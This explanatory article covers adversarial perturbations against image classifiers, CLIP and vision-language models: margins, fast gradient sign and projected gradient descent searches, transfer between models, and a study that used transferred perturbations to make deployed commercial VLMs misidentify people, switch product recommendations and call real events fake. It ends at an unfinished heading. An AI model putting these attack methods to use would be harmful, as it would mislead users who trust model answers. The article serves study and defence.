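# How small changes to an image flip a vision model's choice

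## How a vision model turns an image into a choice

A vision model is a program, trained on a large collection of images, that takes a picture and returns a choice, such as a name for the object in it, the caption that fits it best, or an answer to a question about it. The model can change that choice when someone alters the picture so slightly that a person notices little or no difference. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, gave a photograph to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a publicly available model that accepts images and text, and asked whether it contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes". They then shifted the photograph two pixels to the left, moving the pixels pushed off the left edge to the right edge, and the answer changed to "no".

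A flip is a change in the option a model selects when someone slightly alters the image and nothing else. Intra-model brittleness is the tendency of one model to flip while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Large commercial systems also flip. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under small changes in exposure and found flips in all four.

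### From pixels to scores

To a computer, a colour image is an array of whole numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, for its red, green and blue intensity, ranging from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture, which comes to 1,440,000 numbers. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on those numbers.

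An image classifier computes a score for each label in a fixed list. The simplest version, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel value by a weight belonging to the label, adds up the products, and adds a constant. Li and colleagues give an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9, compared with −96.8 for "cat". Brightening the second pixel by one level raises the dog score by 1.3, which is that pixel's weight for "dog", and lowers the cat score by 0.5. A deep network has many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores, so a given pixel no longer has one fixed effect, but the scores still change continuously with the pixel values.

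Most models convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax never changes the order, so the option with the highest score also has the highest probability.

An image-text matching model doesn't need a fixed list of labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N matching pairs and adjusts both networks so that the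 embeddings in the N true pairs point in similar directions and those in the N² − N wrong pairings do not. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each candidate label. *CLIPure* (2025) gives the usual template, "a photo of a" followed by the label. CLIP predicts the label whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Before the softmax, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 as the scale, so a cosine difference of 0.01 between two captions becomes a score difference of 1. The same comparison works with one text and many images, as when a model picks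 a product photo to match a description.

A vision-language model (VLM) produces text using three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, a connector converts these into a form the language model can take in, and the language model generates the text. There are two ways to get a choice from a VLM. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, computes the log probability the model assigns to each option given the image and the question, and takes the option with the highest value. Ordinary users instead let the model write its answer. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), appends one token, and repeats. Under greedy decoding, it always appends the most probable token.

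A model therefore writes an answer as a long series of choices, each dependent on the text so far, and one changed token near the start can alter everything after it. Jung and colleagues show this with Qwen3-VL-8B and two nearly identical pictures of a robot at work, with slightly different exposure. The two outputs match word for word until one continues with "a new task" and the other with "another task". Either wording is acceptable, but the two texts go on to predict different actions.

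### The decision margin

Classifier, matching model and VLM all finish with the same operation, which is to take the option with the highest score. The scores can creep up and down as the pixels change, but the output has no such freedom. It stays exactly as it was until a rival option draws level, and then it switches completely. How near an image is to that point is its decision margin, the gap between the score of the selected option and the score of its strongest rival. In the notation of Wani and colleagues, with $s(o \mid x)$ for the score of option $o$ on image $x$ and $o^*$ for the selected option,

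$$\text{margin}(x) = s(o^* \mid x) - \max_{o \neq o^*} s(o \mid x).$$

Suppose a CLIP-style model scores two photographs against three captions, and the same mild edit to each photograph lowers its "cat" score by 0.2 and raises its "dog" score by 0.3. These numbers are invented, and each score is 100 times the cosine similarity.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Selected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
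| Photo A, original | 29.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 | cat | 4.0 |
| Photo A, edited | 28.8 | 25.3 | 21.0 | cat | 3.5 |
| Photo B, original | 26.2 | 25.9 | 21.0 | cat | 0.3 |
| Photo B, edited | 26.0 | 26.2 | 21.0 | dog | 0.2 |

Photo A keeps its label and photo B flips. After a softmax, the probability of "cat" for photo B falls only from about 57% to 45%, but anyone who receives only the label gets a different animal. If an edit moves no score by more than δ, the top score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ, so the choice cannot change when the top score's margin over every rival exceeds 2δ. An edit that raises all the scores by the same amount, however large, does not change the choice.

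Images with thin margins can flip, but a large enough change in the scores can also flip an image with a wide margin. In the butterfly example, Rosenfeld and colleagues tracked the probability of the answer as they shifted the photograph by different offsets. The probability swung by large amounts, rather than staying near 50% and occasionally crossing it.

When a model writes out a long answer, each token has its own margin. Jung and colleagues compared 2,775 tokens at which the outputs for the original and edited images diverged with 88,071 tokens at which they agreed. The two most probable tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability at 93.0% of the points where the outputs diverged, compared with 11.7% of the points where they agreed. But the margin in the run on the unedited image barely helped predict which images would flip, since the chance of a flip only ranged from 0.48 to 0.60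 across different margins. A plausible explanation is that a long answer contains many tokens with small margins, and it is hard to tell from the unedited run which of them an edit will change.

### What counts as a flip

A flip, as Jung and colleagues define it, is a change from the model's own answer on the unedited image, whether or not that answer was right. A flip can therefore correct a mistake as well as cause one. Wani and colleagues counted both kinds for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM, on SEED-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. Over 27,944 trials with slightly shifted images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4% because these 1,312 flips mostly cancelled out. Accuracy also misses every flip from one wrong answer to another. Many errors involve no flip, since a model can give the same wrong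 answer before and after the edit.

A flip is a change in one model's choice when the image is edited and the model's weights stay the same. Two models with different weights may disagree about the same photograph without either one flipping under any edit tried. An edit that flips one model can leave another model's choice unchanged, which is why Jung and colleagues label flips separately for each model.

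Chance is harder to exclude as the cause of a changed answer, because many VLMs in everyday use draw each token at random according to its probability. The same model can therefore answer the same question about the same image differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched this sampling off. Jung and colleagues used greedy decoding on the models they could run themselves, fed in one input at a time and fixed the remaining sources of randomness. When they repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 outputs were identical. For those models, a changed answer must come from the changed image. An outside tester has less control over a model that a company serves over the internet, so a careful test would also submit the unedited image several times to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

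### What "small" can mean

The size of an edit can be measured in several ways, which can give very different results. Adversarial perturbations are image changes found by searching for ones that flip the model's choice. Research on them usually sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed. Most often the budget limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the array. With ε = 8, every value may change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The L2 distance measures total change by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) also lists L0, the number of pixels changed, and L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

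Raising all 1,440,000 numbers in the earlier 800 by 600 picture by 8 gives an L∞ distance of 8 and an L2 distance of 9,600. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 gives a distance of 255 by both measures. The change to one number is therefore much larger than the faint overall brightening by L∞, but much smaller by L2.

Neither measure closely matches how different two pictures look to a person. If the same picture is filled with vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sliding it one pixel sideways swaps black and white in every column. Every number changes by 255, so the L2 distance is 306,000, the largest possible between two pictures of that size, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Painting the whole picture mid-grey erases the stripes, but the L2 distance is only half as large.

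Photographs show a milder version of the same effect. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a portrait of Einstein and computed the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. Small sideways shifts gave errors of 871 and 873 with a negligible loss of visible quality, while heavy JPEG compression and blurring, both plain to see, gave errors of 309 and 308. Other L distances have the same problem. Wang and Bovik added a constant to every pixel of an image, which brightens it evenly, and then added the same constant with a random sign at each pixel, which covers the image in noise. The two results look nothing alike, but they are equally far from the original by every L distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested these distances against people's judgments and found that none of them fits human perception of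 small changes. Several more elaborate measures also failed, including one built on a neural network's embeddings.

Perceptual colour difference, usually written ΔE, partly reflects how people see colour. It converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space where distances roughly match how different two colours look. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for CIEDE2000, a refined version of the formula: a difference below 1 is imperceptible, from 1 to 2 it shows on close inspection, from 2 to 10 it shows at a glance, and above 10 the colours are different. Jung and colleagues report an older, simpler version, averaged over all pixels. The measure handles tints and exposure sensibly, but it still compares each pixel with the one in the same position, so the shifted stripes would score 100 because black is compared with white everywhere.

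The remaining option is to judge an edit by whether it preserves the meaning of the picture, without using a number. Most tests of mild edits rely on this, and a mild edit can be visible. Jung and colleagues changed the exposure by between 0.45 and 0.65 of a photographic stop, where a full stop doubles or halves the light. Someone comparing the two versions side by side could well notice the difference, but would still answer the question the same way.

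Whether a change preserves an image's meaning depends on the question, though. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees, which cannot matter for whether there is an elephant in the room but may matter for whether a squirrel is climbing up. Light pixelation, which replaces each block of pixels with a single colour, leaves a cat recognisable but can make a serial number unreadable. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark, covers the reverse case, with pairs of images in which a minimal edit, such as a new value on a printed label, changes the correct answer. A model fails on such a pair if it doesn't change its choice.

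## Perturbations searched for to change the decision

A random change too faint to see rarely flips a model's choice, but a search for one that does almost always succeeds. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this in deep image classifiers, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used optimisation to search for the smallest change, by L2 distance, that would make the network output that label. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one demonstration, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or 1.7 levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

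Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples. The idea also originated in computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013, used a similar search against several common kinds of classifier. It focused on applications where someone has a reason to evade the classifier.

The discovery was puzzling because these networks did well on new images, and one would expect a picture that looks the same to get the same label. Early explanations attributed this weakness to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers have it too, and that for linear classifiers one can work out exactly why.

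### The linear case

In the four-pixel example earlier, brightening the second pixel by one level raised the dog score by 1.3 and lowered the cat score by 0.5. It therefore widened the margin of "dog" over "cat" by 1.8, and 1.8 is that pixel's weight in the margin. Every pixel value has such a weight. If $x$ is the list of pixel values and $w$ the list of their weights in the margin, then

$$\text{margin}(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

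where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the pixel values and $b$ is a constant. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the margin by $w \cdot \eta$ and does nothing else. The two options draw level when $w \cdot \eta = -\text{margin}(x)$, and anything beyond that flips the choice.

Suppose no pixel value may move by more than ε, which is an L∞ limit. The most damaging change lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. Each value then takes ε times the size of its weight off the margin, and together they take off $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The smallest budget that brings the options level is

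$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_1}.$$

Under an L2 limit, it is more effective to change pixels with larger weights by larger amounts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of L2 length $r$ can lower the margin by at most $r \lVert w \rVert_2$, where $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The perturbation achieves this maximum reduction when it points directly opposite to $w$, so the smallest sufficient length is $\text{margin}(x) / \lVert w \rVert_2$. When there are more than two options, each rival has its own weights and its own distance, and the shortest distance determines the smallest sufficient perturbation. The nearest rival need not be the one with the second-highest score.

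A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. In this invented example, every weight has size 0.001 (some positive, some negative) and the margin is 0.5. Changing one value from black to full intensity moves the margin by only 0.001, a five-hundredth of what a flip needs. But $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is 150.5, so the required budget is 0.5 / 150.5 = 0.0033, or about 0.85 grey levels out of 255. Image files usually store whole levels, and moving every value by one level in the right direction would be invisible but would reduce the margin by 0.59, which is enough to flip the decision.

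Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change to the score is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For weights of a given size, this change grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of unaltered digits and on 99% of digits altered with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A change of that size, 64 grey levels, is plainly visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without difficulty. To a human eye, the added pattern had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

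### Searched-for changes and random noise

A change of exactly the same size to the 224 by 224 picture has much less effect if a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half of the 150,528 contributions widen the margin and half narrow it, so they almost cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, whereas $n$ aligned signs add up to $n$. The random change is therefore weaker by a factor of $n / \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. It typically moves the margin by 0.0013, compared with 0.5 for the searched-for change.

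A larger budget hardly helps random noise flip the decision. At 8 grey levels, a budget researchers often use, random signs typically move the margin by 0.012, and a flip needs a move of 0.5, about 41 times as much. Noise would typically move the margin that far only if each value changed by about 329 levels, which is more than the scale's 255.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap in real, nonlinear networks. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits and computed perturbations for each, with an average size of about 0.06 on the 0–1 scale. Each network misclassified all of its altered digits. Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above the 2.0% to 2.1% on unaltered digits. In a separate comparison, accuracy was still 51% after they added noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the linear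 calculation would give searching an advantage of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The size-1 noise was about 16 times larger than the perturbations and caused errors on about half the images, which is roughly in line with that figure.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the maximum amount allowed. It still misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by searched-for perturbations, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise. The noise helped little because it did not produce the kind of image that later fooled the network.

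A successful search proves that at least one image within the perturbation budget changes the model's decision. It does not show how often a phone, a website or a careless crop will produce such an image. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to find.

The factor of 388 isn't enough to answer that question either, because mild edits are not random-sign noise. Shifting a photograph by two pixels or changing its exposure moves neighbouring values together, in a pattern that depends on the picture. Near a sharp edge, a shift can change a value by 100 levels or more. Although such edits aren't chosen to lower the margin, the effects of the individual changes don't have to cancel as they do with random-sign noise.

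### Searching with gradients

The gradient serves as a local substitute for the fixed pixel weights that a deep network lacks. It gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which some quantity changes as that value changes, starting from the present image. To train a network, developers use a procedure called backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which they then adjust. A search for perturbations keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

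The quantity is usually the loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the correct label. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

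$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two labels, this method finds exactly the worst-case change derived above. For a deep network, it treats the network as linear across the whole budget. This is crude, but it worked well enough to support the paper's argument. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, one type of deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a similar network misclassified 87.15%. In the paper's best-known illustration, a change with a budget of 0.007 made GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, label a picture of a panda "gibbon".

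Projected gradient descent replaces the single jump with many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the usual benchmark for testing defences. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

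where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which keeps the image inside the budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out the full procedure. The search begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient there, moves every value by α, and then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the valid range of pixel values. It repeats this a fixed number of times, and a careful tester runs the whole search from several random starting points and keeps the worst result.

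For example, a pixel with a value of 120 and a budget of 8 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. With a step size of 2, it reaches 128 after four steps if every step raises it, and the projection undoes any further increase. If the gradient changes sign halfway because other pixels have changed, the value starts to fall, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations and tested it on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 levels. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% when the one-step method searched for perturbations, to 50.0% with seven small steps, and to 45.8% with twenty. Only the thoroughness of the search changed between these three tests, so a weak search overestimates robust accuracy.

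To check whether a better search could find a far more damaging perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations were quite different from one another. They were about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. So an image has a great many unrelated weak spots of about equal severity. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated cases that such methods miss.

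### Where the linear picture fails

Many image networks are built from units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is exactly linear in the pixels. When a unit switches, the network becomes a different linear function. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every such switch along a straight line between two images. They applied it to networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, following the line from each image to the version altered by the one-step method.

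If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie on the same linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line between them crossed many pieces, generally more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Neighbouring pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average discrepancy was more than 250%, so the slope at the original image evidently describes the rest of the path poorly.

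Other results fit with this. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of about 63% to 69% for the one-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with budgets from 2 to 32 levels. In a linear model, a budget 16 times larger would take 16 times as much off the margin, which should cause many more errors. Mądry and colleagues also found that their perturbations agreed less with the starting gradient as the budget grew, and a few pointed partly against it. When they trained networks on one-step examples with a large budget, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to the multi-step search.

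A weaker form of the linear account still holds. For small budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to do nearly as well as many. A search only needs to bring the margin below zero within the budget, and a very large number of small, coordinated changes is a good way to do that even if the slope varies. For a deep network, dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components gives only a first estimate of the distance to a flip, and the true distance can be shorter or longer. Whether near-linearity is also the underlying cause of the problem is a separate dispute.

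### Transfer between models

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their commercial models. This offers limited protection because perturbations often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed with one model also flips another model's decision.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how well perturbations computed for one of the three small digit networks transferred to the others. They had split 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained the third on the second half, so the third shared no training images with the other two. Perturbations computed for the first network always fooled it. They produced error rates of 26.2% on the second network and 5.9% on the third, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the perturbations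 up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while those for equally strong noise stayed below 3%.

A transferred perturbation is normally weaker than one computed for the model itself. Mądry and colleagues tested their resistant CIFAR-10 network with perturbations from a seven-step search. Those computed with the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Those computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a version with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%, almost the same as on unaltered images. A model may therefore look stable in a test that uses only transferred perturbations, yet flip easily when the search uses its own gradients.

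### Tests on deployed models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether perturbations could make a widely used commercial VLM give a confident answer about the wrong thing while its user sees an ordinary picture. They computed all the perturbations on publicly available CLIP models, without access to the private systems' weights, and then asked the deployed models everyday questions about the altered images. Most tests used a budget of 8 levels. They tested six models released between April 2025 and April 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

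The most systematic test involved identifying people. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of each of ten public figures in nine ways, each meant to make models identify the person as one of the other nine. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people from photographs, and asked the other four models who was in each of the 90 images.

| Model | Named the intended other person | Did not name the person shown |
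|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Hiding who someone is was much easier than making the model identify them as a particular other person. The right-hand column counts any answer that fails to name the person, so it would equal a flip rate only if the model named all ten people correctly from the unaltered photographs. The middle column is stronger evidence that the alterations changed the answer, because a model that simply misidentified a difficult photograph would be unlikely to name the one person the researchers had chosen. Impersonation succeeded more often when both people were of the same gender and least often, at 23%, when the researchers altered photographs of men to pass for women, although ten people are too few to support firm conclusions about gender.

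For product recommendations, Zhang and colleagues describe individual demonstrations and give no success rates. In one, they showed the models a $440 Casio G-Shock and a $50 entry-level watch and asked which to buy. Every model recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the picture of the cheap watch so that models would take it for a Rolex, and every model switched to it. In another demonstration, all six models preferred an Apple Watch to a less expensive Samsung. The researchers then altered the Apple Watch picture so that models would take it for a toy, this time with a budget of only 4 levels. Most of the models reversed their recommendation according to the paper's main text, but all of them did according to a figure caption.

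They also tried ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, on a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches. They had replaced one product's picture with an altered picture of a candy watch, and the agent recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. These are clear flips, because the researchers had the models' choices on the unaltered pictures for both watch comparisons. A recommendation can therefore change in this way, but how often it would change across a whole catalogue is unknown.

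A third test included the two models that the identification test left out. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, and asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of runs, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated portrait of a woman next to its altered version, it described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT also identified the images as showing two different people. All three models could tell which image had been manipulated when asked, but they did not connect the noise they detected with the fact that the images were otherwise the same.

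### Relevance outside the laboratory

Sceptics have long thought adversarial examples have little practical importance, because calling a panda a gibbon does little harm and someone who wants to defeat a camera can often do it more simply, for instance with a sticker. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) noted that standard perturbations do not reliably work when the viewpoint changes or a real camera adds noise, but they also made three-dimensional objects that did fool classifiers. In a technical blog post, *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, NVIDIA adds that attackers can rarely alter every pixel of an image. More often they can change part of a physical object, and then they have less need to keep the change invisible.

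Zhang and colleagues reply that people now use these models differently, asking a VLM whether a news picture is genuine or which product to buy, and that many trust the answer without checking it. Users can easily spot a wrong label, but they have no such warning when a fluent paragraph describes something other than the picture. Hiding the change is therefore very important here, though it hardly matters for a sticker on a road sign. The difficulties with cameras and pixel access also mostly disappear, because someone who uploads a product photo or posts a picture controls the whole file. Because the methods in the study are about a decade old, Zhang and colleagues regard the success rates as a lower bound.

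I find no reason in the physical-world objections to doubt this for uploaded images, but the reply has limits of its own.

In the identification test, the rate at which models named the intended person fell to nearly zero for every model at a budget of 4 levels. At 8 levels, the changes were sometimes barely noticeable and sometimes apparent, especially in high-resolution pictures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these faintly visible patterns partly explain why the perturbations transfer so well. If so, invisible perturbations might transfer less well.

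Pictures with prominent text were harder to alter successfully, probably because VLMs read text well. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32 levels, four times the usual. Long answers could also reveal the deception. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes over new ones, but praised their "Air Jordan styling", which an attentive buyer might well question.

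Zhang and colleagues chose their starting pictures and targets by hand. This matters more for the product demonstrations, where a different pair of watches might have given a different result, than for the identification test, which covered every pairing of the ten people. They write that attacks by real sellers or propagandists may start to appear, but they report none.

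## Measuring the smallest change that flips a decision

The exact formula for the distance to a flip works only for linear classifiers, so for deep networks researchers find upper and lower bounds on the distance. If a search finds a perturbation that flips the decision, the distance is at most the size of that perturbation. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound by showing that no perturbation below a certain size flips the decision.

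### Two quantities and one curve

The minimal flipping distance of an image $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation $\eta$ that changes the model's choice:

$$r(x) = \min \{\, \lVert \eta \rVert : \text{choice}(x + \eta) \neq \text{choice}(x) \,\}.$$

The double bars stand for the tester's chosen measure of size, usually L∞ or L2. The distance $r(x)$ describes a single image. Robust accuracy is the share of images in a test set that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within a fixed budget ε. An image counts towards it if the model classifies the original correctly and $r(x)$ is greater than ε.

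Suppose a model misclassifies one of five photographs with no perturbation, and the smallest distances that flip the other four are 1, 3, 6 and 12 levels. Its accuracy starts at 80% and falls to 60% at a budget of 1, 40% at 3, 20% at 6 and zero at 12. In a plot of accuracy against budget, the height of the curve is the robust accuracy at that budget, and each drop occurs at the minimal flipping distance of some image.

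Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, measured accuracy at six budgets for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations of up to 8 levels. They used four search methods, and these are the lowest accuracies that any of the four produced:

| Budget in levels (L∞) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 66.8% | 41.2% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The curve passes 50% between 6 and 7 levels, so half the images are either wrong from the start or flip within that distance. It falls from 41.2% at 8 levels to 19.8% at 12, so about 21% of the images flip between those distances, assuming the searches found the smallest perturbations. The curve drops much sooner for a model without such training. Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary CLIP model on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% on unaltered pictures to 0.75% at 8 levels.

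Two models can have similar robust accuracy at one budget and very different robust accuracy at another. Durgule trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, one to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale and the other up to 0.2. Their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3% at a budget of 0.1, but 8.4% and 68.2% at 0.2.

Durgule also recorded how the loss grew during each search to test whether it indicates a network's robustness. The loss grew almost identically for both networks, and Durgule concluded that loss curves do not reliably separate strong networks from weak ones. However, these searches used a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so similar curves are expected. The gradients are more informative. At the start of the search, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for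 the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the other. A steady gradient is therefore a poor sign of robustness, at least in this small architecture.

### Why a failed search proves little

Finding one perturbation that flips the model's choice proves that a flip is possible for that image and budget, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is impossible, because a better search might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The size of the smallest flipping perturbation that a search finds is likewise an upper bound on the minimal flipping distance, because a smaller one may exist.

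Testers can rarely check every possible change to an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy under the usual limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Test results therefore depend on how well testers search, and for several years many of their searches were poor.

### Defences that hid gradients

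In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The developers had tested each defence against searches with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless to the search. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the developers had set.

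Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, and occasionally flips one digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. The encoding's developers devised their own search for this case, but the network still had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and replacing it with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients.

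Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classification, so each gradient applied to only one random version of the image. The developers' strongest search reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a search over many more random versions as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random versions, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

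A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up the image with a very long chain of computations, which made gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to reduce it to 9%. In all these cases, most images were still close to a flip, and the defence had only stopped the usual searches from finding it.

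Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step search does better than a search with many steps.
- A search without access to the network does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Random sampling finds flips that a gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not produce more flips.
- Some images do not flip even with an unlimited budget, which would allow the search to replace the whole picture.

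Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is not proof, because a defence can hide gradients without producing any of the five signs.

### Combining searches in AutoAttack

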